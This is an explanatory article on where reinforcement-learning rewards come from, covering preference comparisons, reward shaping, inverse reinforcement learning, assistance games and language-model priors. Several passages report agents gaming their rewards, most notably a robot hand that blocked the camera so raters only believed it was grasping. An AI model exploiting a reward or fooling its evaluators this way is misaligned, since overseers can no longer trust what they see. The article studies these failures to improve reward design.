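# Reward Functions from Sources Other Than Human Preference Comparisons

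## What is a reward function, and why look beyond human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to get a high numerical score. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns the step a number, called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

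A robot arm in front of a chest with three drawers is given the instruction "open the middle drawer". The state is the position of the arm and the drawers, and an action is a small movement of the joints. The simplest reward function gives 1 when the middle drawer opens, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.99, a policy that opens the drawer at step 50 gets a return of about 0.61, one that needs 200 steps gets about 0.13, and one that smoothly opens the top drawer gets 0. In this set-up, only the reward function distinguishes the middle drawer from the other two.

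Somebody has to supply that function, and the simple version is hard to learn from because an untrained arm may move aimlessly for a very long time before it opens a drawer. Designers therefore add terms for the distance between hand and handle, for a firm grip, and for slow, safe movement, each with its own weight. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that every added term is another way for the reward to diverge from the task. Hand-written sums like this work for some problems. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a standard simulated walker, whose reward combines staying upright, moving forward and a penalty on effort. Nobody has a comparable formula for how helpful an answer is or how tidy a kitchen is.

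### Learning a reward from comparisons

The best-known way round the problem is to show people two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the version from which most later work descends. Their agent acts, and a person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network then learns to predict those choices. This network is a reward model, a learned model that serves as the reward function, and the agent trains against its output while new comparisons keep coming in. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If R(A) and R(B) are the summed rewards of clips A and B, then

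P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Raters should prefer a clip with a total reward of 3 to a clip with a total of 1 about 88 per cent of the time, and should choose each of two clips with equal totals half the time. Training finds the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95 per cent.

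The formula depends only on the difference between R(A) and R(B). Adding 100 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so comparisons never fix the absolute level of a reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a convenient approximation, not as a claim that human values really are single numbers. It recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons held back from training and by the behaviour it produces, and warns against reading its raw score as a measure of worth.

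The method has an advantage over writing formulas and giving demonstrations because a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to define or perform one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a clumsier flip. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that 700 comparisons brought the agent close to the performance of one trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

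### Where comparisons run short

The most obvious limit of human comparisons is cost. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 labels at about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage, which is less than a cent per label. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition November 2026) puts one human preference on a language model's output at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, compared with less than a cent for a judgement by a strong model. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Much of the increase in the price per human label since 2017 is probably due to harder comparisons. Raters can see at a glance which simulated robot is closer to a backflip, but comparing two long technical answers takes reading and often expertise.

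Even with many labels, human raters can compare only a small part of what an agent might do. N clips form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which studies reward learning for a simulated robot arm, starts from the fact that nobody can label them all. A thousand clips form 499,500 pairs, which would take one rater more than 400 hours at three seconds per answer, the fastest average that Christiano and colleagues report. Their method asks about the pairs for which the predictions of several copies of the reward model differ most, but they call this a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

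Comparisons also become outdated, because a learning agent moves into situations that no rater has seen. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A drawer robot could go wrong in the same way if every early clip showed an arm that failed to reach the chest. Raters would have taught it that being near the chest is good, but not which handle to pull. Lambert reports the same problem with language models, where developers want comparisons of answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, and so have to keep buying new comparisons.

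Raters cannot judge some behaviour, and money does less to remove this limit than any other. OpenAI trained a robot hand to grasp an object, but it instead placed itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The team drew thick white lines into the scene to help raters judge depth, which solved that case. A better view does not reveal everything, however. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties on joint force from their robotics tasks because a person watching a video cannot see force. In the drawer task, a rater with one frontal camera might not notice that the arm is straining the runners, or that the drawer sprang half shut after the clip ended. Judging becomes harder as agents become more capable, since long proofs and large programs are harder to check than clips of a hopping robot.

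### What training does with a reward

Whatever its source, a reward matters through the policy it produces. For language models, and for many robots, training begins from a policy that already behaves sensibly, and developers do not want to lose that. They therefore maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over behaviours drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Write π₀(x) for the probability of behaviour x under the old policy, r(x) for its reward and 1/β for the weight of the penalty. The best possible new policy is then

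π′(x) = π₀(x) · exp(β · r(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. (Lambert, like most of the literature on language models, uses β for the weight of the penalty itself, so that the exponent becomes r/β.) The derivation takes a few lines. Multiply the objective by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and gather everything under one logarithm. What remains is the KL divergence between π and π′, minus log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, only the divergence is left to minimise, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π′.

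The new policy reweights the old one, multiplying each behaviour's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that before training the arm opens the top drawer 50 per cent of the time, the middle one 30 per cent and the bottom one 20 per cent, and that the reward is 1 for the middle drawer and 0 for the others. The middle drawer's probability rises to 76 per cent with β = 2 and to over 98 per cent with β = 5. The top drawer stays two and a half times as likely as the bottom one because their rewards are equal. A behaviour that the old policy never produces stays at zero, whatever its reward. Errors in the reward are also exponentiated, so a slightly inflated score for the wrong drawer can become a strong tendency to open it.

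*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) offers a second interpretation of the formula. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence, and multiplies each one by how well that possibility fits the evidence. Here the prior is the old policy. If rewards are never positive, exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that a behaviour counts as optimal. The trained policy is then the prior updated on the information that the behaviour was optimal. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory, and *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) builds on the same idea for sequences of states and actions in control. On this view, a reward function is a claim about which behaviours are good, and β sets how much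 weight that claim gets in training.

### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

Comparisons and hand-written formulas both aim to state the goal, whereas reward shaping adds a term to an existing reward so that the agent learns faster. Careless bonuses often do harm, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such a term is harmless. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on that paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and because it can repeat this forever, it scores more by never arriving. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and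 Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards the goal but did not punish it for heading away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The remedy is to charge for going back exactly what the agent earned for going forward. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is, and adds to each move from s to s′ the term

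F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, Klassen sets the potentials along the road to 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so the round trip loses 2, as it did without a bonus. In the drawer task, Φ could be minus the distance from the hand to the middle handle. The arm would then gain nothing by waving back and forth.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If Q(s, a) is the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The same amount is subtracted for every action available in s, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The argument holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Without discounting, the potential must also be zero where an attempt ends. Otherwise, a designer who gave a higher final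 potential to an open top drawer than to an open middle one would change the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other form of added term preserves the optimal policies in every environment, so a designer who uses another form needs to know more about the particular environment.

Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the potential-based shaping term to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of Q, has the same effect as starting the estimates at Φ. A bad potential therefore does not change the optimal policy but can make it very slow to find. The ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, which is what the agent is trying to learn. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* notes that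 the theorem does not supply a good approximation to it. Shaping also does not correct a wrong goal, so if the original reward favours the top drawer, the shaped reward does too.

### Other places to find a reward

A designer can look for the missing knowledge in what people do, or in a pretrained model, which has already been trained on large amounts of general data such as web text and images. Yu and colleagues classify rewards by whether a person or a model supplies them and by whether the evidence is a demonstration, a goal or a preference. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, is the oldest of the alternatives, but many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Lambert covers newer ones from language-model training: judgements by a model that follows written principles, rubrics (written lists of criteria that a model uses to score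 an answer) and verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes. For robots, vision-language models, which relate images or video to text, can score camera recordings. All of these methods reduce the need for human comparisons, but each relies on an assumption of its own.

| Source of reward | What it reads | What it assumes about the values it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons | A person's choice between two clips or answers | Raters can see what matters, and one number per behaviour explains their choices |
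| Human behaviour | Demonstrations and other recorded actions | People pursue what they value, with errors of a known kind |
| Language model as a guide to the intended reward | An instruction, often together with behaviour | This person means what people usually mean by such words |
| Language model's common sense and moral judgement | A hand-written reward and a description of the situation | Norms common in written text apply to the case at hand |
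| Reward code written by a model | A task description and the variables of the simulator | The goal reduces to quantities a program can measure |
| Judgement by a model | Answers or behaviours, often with written principles | The model applies the principles as their writers would |
| Rubric | An answer and a list of criteria | The list covers what makes an answer good, with the right weights |
| Automatic check | A final answer or the result of a test | Passing the check amounts to doing the task |
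| Unmodified vision-language model | Camera images and a sentence | A scene that matches the sentence is a scene in which the task is done |
| Reward model trained for robots | Video and an instruction | Progress looks the same in new scenes as in the training videos |

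## What can be inferred from what people do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000. They assumed that the observed person acts optimally, and looked for the reward under which that person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They needed the margin because optimality alone rules out few reward functions. A reward of zero for every action, for example, makes every behaviour optimal.

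Copying people's behaviour would avoid the search for a reward. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the simplest method, behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. A policy cloned from people opening a chest of drawers has little information about how to open a cupboard, and is unlikely to become better than the people it copies. A reward function can apply to the cupboard too, and an agent can pursue it more skilfully than the demonstrator did. The review describes language model training in the same terms. The text so far is the state and the next word is roughly the action, but the reward is missing, so developers have to build one from data.

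### Noisy rationality

People make mistakes, so most later IRL assumes only that they choose better options more often than worse ones. In the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality, a person who chooses from a set of options picks option c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. (Here β describes a person. In the earlier formula for KL-regularised training, it was one divided by the weight of the penalty.) By Bayesian inference, an observer who sees the choice c multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward by P(c | r) and rescales to get the posterior, the probability of each reward after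 the evidence.

Suppose a person walks from the door of a room to a chest of drawers. The straight path crosses a rug and takes 4 steps, and the path around the rug takes 6. Reward A depends only on time and subtracts 1 for each step. Reward B also subtracts 1 for each step, plus another 4 for crossing the rug. The observer at first considers A and B equally likely, sets β to 1, and sees the person walk around the rug.

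| Candidate reward | Return across the rug | Return around it | P(around) | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only time matters | −4 | −6 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| B: time and the rug matter | −8 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

A second walk around the rug would raise the probability of B to 98 per cent. If β were 0.1, the first walk would raise it only to 55 per cent, because such a careless walker often takes the worse path. The available options matter just as much. If a chair had blocked the rug, the person could only have gone around, so P(around) would be 1 under both rewards and the walk would be no evidence for either.

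A longer sequence of behaviour involves a choice at every step. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, applies the same formula to each action, with the expected future return in place of r(c). The modelled person chooses almost at random when the actions have similar expected returns and nearly always picks the best one when the difference is large.

People differ from this model in ways that random noise does not capture. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several models of people building houses in a game based on Minecraft. One model was trained to maximise reward with some randomness, which approximates Boltzmann choice, and another was trained to imitate recorded play. Cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives people's actual actions lower probability, was about 12 for the reward maximiser and about 2 for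 the imitator. The reward maximiser also finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 per cent.

### A written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also something people do, and Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treated it as behaviour to be explained. A designer tries out a reward in some training environment and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. The paper's core assumption is that designers are more likely to write a given reward the better the resulting training behaviour is by the standard they really have in mind:

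P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the expected return, measured by the intended reward, of a robot that follows the written one in the training environment.

In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider lava, and the training maps contain none. Rewards that punish lava, ignore it or favour it would all have produced the same behaviour in training, so the reward she wrote is no evidence of how the robot should treat lava. A robot that reasons this way can identify situations where its reward function is unreliable.

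The exact posterior takes a lot of computation because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward that Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it, either by sampling a few such rewards or by having the robot treat its own behaviour in training as expert demonstrations and run ordinary IRL on them. To use the uncertainty, their robot drew a sample of rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. Maximising the expected reward would have ignored the uncertainty, since that amounts to planning with the average of the candidate rewards.

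In small grid worlds, this robot avoided the lava, while a robot that followed the reward exactly as written drove through it. In another set of tests, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but on the new maps lava looked like the target to one of them. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors indicated. It also did well when it saw only 50 raw numbers for each cell and had no label for lava, but less well when the designer's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target. The designers in these experiments were simulated, and the model does not cover systematic mistakes. A robot that plans for the worst case and avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold.

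### The unbroken vase

A robot can sometimes infer what people care about from the state of the room they have been using. In an example from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019), Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in between. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she did not care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she does.

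The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the present state. For each candidate reward, it adds up the probabilities of those sequences, assuming Alice is noisily rational, and selects the reward that makes the present state most probable. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the one Alice specified.

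Shah and colleagues tested a robot using their method in small grid worlds against two others, one that avoids any change to its surroundings and one that avoids making states unreachable. All three left the vase alone. When the room contained a moving toy train, the robot that avoided change smashed the train to keep it in place. In another world, Alice specified no reward, but two apples lay in a basket near some trees, and only the robot using the new method went on harvesting. It was also the only one to put a fresh battery into the train without being told to. It had inferred that Alice wanted the train to run because the train was running and a battery was missing.

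The method failed when a vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot had no evidence that she did and walked through it. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, the robot avoided the vase, because it then considered pasts in which she might have broken it.

The robot in these tests had an exact model of its environment and a list of the features that might matter, and it needed an estimate of how long Alice had been acting. If it assumes that she has had 100 steps and finds only two apples in the basket, it infers that she hardly wanted apples. The method also misses whatever people value but never had to work for, such as oxygen in the air. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to list every possible past by training models that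 simulate human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, its algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single state sampled while an expert policy was performing it.

### One formula for many signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all these methods fit one scheme. Interpreting a signal requires the set of options the person chose from and a rule, called the grounding, that maps each option to behaviour that a reward function can score. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of the person's choice under any candidate reward function, and the robot uses these probabilities to infer the reward.

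| Signal | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | Either of the two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
| Demonstration | Any path | The path itself |
| A push on the robot's arm | Any push | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| The off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Staying still from that moment, or carrying on as planned |
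| An instruction | Any other instruction | All behaviour consistent with the words |
| A written reward | Any other reward | The behaviour it produces in training |
| The state of a room | Any other state | The pasts that lead to it |

If somebody switches off a robot arm as it reaches for the top drawer, they have in effect chosen stopping there over going on. An instruction is also a choice, made from the things the person could have said. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

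When signals are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities, so it can learn from a demonstration, a push and a press of the off switch together. Jeon and colleagues tested robots that could choose which kind of feedback to request, and found that demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. They also warn that the robot may be wrong about which options a person chose from when giving a demonstration, because nobody observes them. If its model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

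### Planner and reward cannot be separated by observation

All these methods assume how a person's reward turns into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They call the link between reward and behaviour the planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy, and that includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. Suppose the observer knows the person's complete policy π, which is what they would do in every state. The observer must then find the pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

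Every reward function fits, because some planner turns it into π. Write −p for the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The following pairs all produce exactly the observed behaviour:

- **(p_π, 0)**: the person wants nothing, and the planner returns π whatever the reward.
- **(p_g, R_π)**: the planner is greedy and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
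- **(−p_g, −R_π)**: the person dislikes everything they do and always picks the worst action.
- **(−p, −R)**, where (p, R) is the true pair: the person wants the opposite of what they really want and pursues it exactly backwards.

The rug example illustrates the last pair. A person with β = −1 whose reward is B with every sign reversed also walks around the rug with probability 0.88, because the two minus signs cancel in the exponent. Observing more walks therefore can't distinguish this person from the one whose reward is B.

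Scientists often use Occam's razor, preferring the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program that generates any fitting pair can also generate π by running the planner on the reward, and a few more lines turn π into any of the first three pairs. Each of these three is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The true pair and its reversal differ by only two minus signs, so they are also nearly equal in complexity. The size of these differences depends on the programming language, and the proof assumes a language in which such basic operations are short.

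The theorem shows that simplicity does not rule out the absurd pairs or distinguish a reward from its opposite. The paper also conjectures, with only informal arguments, that any pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair has to include every human bias and its strength, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and how much it changes what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs over the reasonable ones.

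The observer lacks a normative assumption, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's term for a belief about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned by observing behaviour. The Boltzmann model with a positive β is one example. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

### Would more evidence help?

Watching a person in several tasks helps with the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, but not when the planner is unknown. If people acted optimally, an observer who saw them in enough different environments could recover their reward, up to its scale and zero point. When the planner is unknown, more tasks do not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows the complete policy, and a state can include which task the person is doing. Requiring a single planner for all tasks does not help either,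 because −p is also a single planner, and it fits every task if all the rewards are negated.

Tasks with known goals are more useful. If the observer knows that a person in a maze wants to get out, and the person heads for the exit, then −p is wrong because it would have led them away from the exit. The observer can learn the planner from such tasks, including its biases, and then use it to infer rewards elsewhere. This is consistent with the theorem, because it still depends on two normative assumptions: that the person really wants to leave the maze, and that people plan the same way when nobody knows their goal. The first is hard to dispute in a maze, but the second is more doubtful, since someone who is good at mazes may still be bad at saving for retirement.

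Other measures of simplicity do not solve the observer's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann extended the result to measures that also count running time, although for the two greedy pairs they had to give the planner access to the reward's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the first three pairs, but not mixtures of them.

Examining how a person's brain makes decisions might, in principle, reveal what they want. The paper's example is a poker player, again called Alice, who calls with a strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to please him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Her decision procedure would show which explanation is right if its variables had reliable labels, but nobody has such labels for a brain. A language model is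 another possible source of normative assumptions, since its training text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour.

Assuming that people mostly get what they want is good enough for a robot near a rug. The assumption is most dangerous where people err systematically, because an observer that models people as Boltzmann-rational will infer from a repeated mistake that the person likes the outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and infers that they really like what they bought.

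### Assistance games

An agent often has to act while it is still unsure of the reward. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action, and a_R is the assistant's. Only the person knows θ, which describes the goal. The assistant does best by acting well for the goals it considers likely, watching what the person does, and asking when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

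The rug example shows how to calculate the value of asking a question. Suppose a robot has to make the same trip for the same person. Before it sees the person walk, rewards A and B are equally likely, and either path has an expected return of −6. If it asked which reward was right, it could take the better path and expect −5, so asking is worth 1 point. After it sees the person walk around the rug, it expects −6 from going around without asking and about −5.76 if it asks. Asking is now worth about 0.24 points, so the robot should ask only if the question inconveniences the person by less than that.

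For years researchers could solve assistance games, in which an assistant helps a person whose goal it can't see, only when there were a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for Minecraft, where the goal is a house and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training nearly every block it placed was wrong. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict both the goal and the person's next actions, and during training it searches through possible continuations to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human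 helper. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant often removed the others.

The researchers trained the assistants with a model of human players based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Each player was given the plan of the house, so the model was based on tasks with known goals. The best assistants came from a human model that combined imitation with planning towards the goal. However, a house plan is an unusually clear goal, and the researchers also supplied the collection of houses that the goals came from.

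*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to language-model assistants. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a benchmark of household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less often when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions the longer they reasoned, even where asking would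 have helped. The users in all these experiments were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one step ahead.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of such games that becomes easy to solve if the person chooses actions partly to reveal the goal and the robot interprets them accordingly. When two actions serve the immediate task equally well but only one makes the goal clear, the person can choose that one and resolve the robot's uncertainty in a single step. Standard inference can't distinguish between the two actions because it depends only on how well each serves the task.

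*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game repeated over T rounds in which the person's preferences may change from round to round. It gives efficient learning algorithms that guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than about T^(3/4) and so becomes negligible per round. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee holds only if the person follows a prescribed learning algorithm, the assistant sees the true reward after every round, and preferences do not change in response to earlier rounds. The last condition excludes an assistant that gradually alters what its user wants. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises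 an objection that applies to every assistance game, which is that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one.

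## How can a language model narrow down which reward people have in mind?

When several rewards explain a person's behaviour equally well, an observer has to consider how likely each one was to begin with. For a reward r and a set of demonstrations D, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states Bayes' theorem as

p(r | D) = p(D | r) · p(r) / p(D)

This is the update from the rug example, where the posterior is proportional to the fit to the behaviour, p(D | r), times the prior, p(r).

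In that example, reward A (only time matters) and reward B (the rug matters too) started out equally likely, and one walk around the rug raised the probability of B to 88 per cent. A language model could supply better starting probabilities, since its training text contains many descriptions of how people use rooms. Suppose it gives B only 10 per cent, because few people avoid rugs. The same walk then raises B to 45 per cent, and it takes three walks to reach 98 per cent. If a description of the room says the rug has just been washed, the model might give B 90 per cent, and a single walk would raise that to 98.5 per cent.

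Enough walks will override a bad prior about rugs. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that maximizing a reward produces the same behavior as minimizing its negative, so no number of walks can distinguish the two, and the choice between them has to come from the prior.

### From plausible sentences to probabilities

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LAMPP*, describe a general way to get a prior from a language model. The designer picks an ordinary model of the evidence, such as an image classifier, and decides which unknowns to reason about. The language model then scores how plausible each combination of values for the unknowns is, and Bayes' theorem combines these scores with the evidence. The paper presents the method for both labels and model parameters, so it also covers the weights in a reward function, although the paper's experiments involve labelling objects in images, finding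 objects in houses and recognising actions in videos.

In the image task, a vision model proposes a label for each region of a picture. The language model GPT-3 completes sentences such as "A bathroom has a shower curtain" with "plausible" or "implausible". The relative probability of those two words, rescaled over all objects, becomes the prior for that object in that room. The vision model alone almost always mistook shower curtains for window curtains. With the prior, its score for shower curtains rose by almost 19 points out of 100. The average over 37 kinds of object rose only from 47.8 to 48.3, because most of them did not need the prior.

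Li, Chen and colleagues also tried giving the vision model's labels to GPT-3 as text and having it choose the final labels. This also corrected the shower curtain labels, but the average score fell to 37.5, and the score for toilets fell by 37 points. GPT-3 had no information about which labels the vision model was confident in. When the language model's output is used only as a prior, clear visual evidence can override it.

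A designer would do the same for rewards by describing each candidate reward in words and having the language model score it for a particular person and situation. REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system for asking clarifying questions, does roughly this with a few possible meanings of a request. A reward network has far too many possible settings to list, so most methods use the language model's knowledge in some other way, though researchers still call that knowledge a prior in many of them.

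### Other things called priors

Strictly, a prior over rewards gives each possible reward a probability, which Bayes' theorem multiplies by how well that reward fits behaviour. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also uses a strict prior, but it covers answers, as in the Bayesian reading of KL-regularised training, and the reward must already be known. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers the probability that one answer beats another, given a few example preferences in the prompt. Its prior has no simple formula, so the method trains a network to approximate the posterior directly.

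Other work uses Bayesian ideas more loosely. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose "posterior" is a written summary of what it has learned about its environment and what remains uncertain. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes candidate rewards as program code, and an evolutionary search looks for code that explains expert demonstrations. The model's general knowledge affects which rewards the search considers, but no candidate has a prior probability, and a reward that the model never writes is ruled out however well it would fit the demonstrations.

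The distinction between a strict prior and looser general knowledge matters when the language model is wrong. With a strict prior, one can calculate how much observed behaviour it would take to correct the mistake, as with the three walks around the rug. When the knowledge is used more loosely, that amount depends on the details of the method and usually has to be found by experiment.

### Masked IRL: finding out what matters

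Demonstrations show a robot how to do a task, but not which details of the scene matter. Suppose a person guides a robot arm holding a mug of coffee in a wide curve across a table. They may want to keep the coffee away from a laptop, keep the mug close to someone, or both, or they may just like curved paths. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to narrow down these explanations.

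The reward model is a neural network that takes an instruction and 19 numbers describing the scene: 12 for the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and 7 for the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated paths probable for a noisily rational person. With only a few demonstrations, the network can easily base the reward on a number that just happened to vary with the demonstrated paths, such as the height of the table.

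To prevent this, the language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and marks each number 1 if it matters and 0 if it does not. This list of marks is the mask, m. For "Stay away from the laptop", the positions of the hand and the laptop should get 1. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises the network if its reward changes:

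L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s with number j changed) − r(s) |

The sum runs over the states s in a demonstration and the 19 numbers j. If changing the table's height moves the reward from 2.0 to 2.3, the penalty grows by 0.3. Changes to the laptop's position add nothing to the penalty, because its mark is 1. The network minimises L_IRL + λ · L_mask, where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

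A simpler method would delete the irrelevant numbers, but if the language model wrongly marked the laptop as irrelevant, no demonstration could teach the network about laptops. With a penalty, enough evidence can outweigh the mistake. In this respect the method resembles using a strict prior, because minimising a misfit plus a penalty amounts to finding the most probable reward under a prior that falls off exponentially with the penalty. Hwang and colleagues do not present it as a prior.

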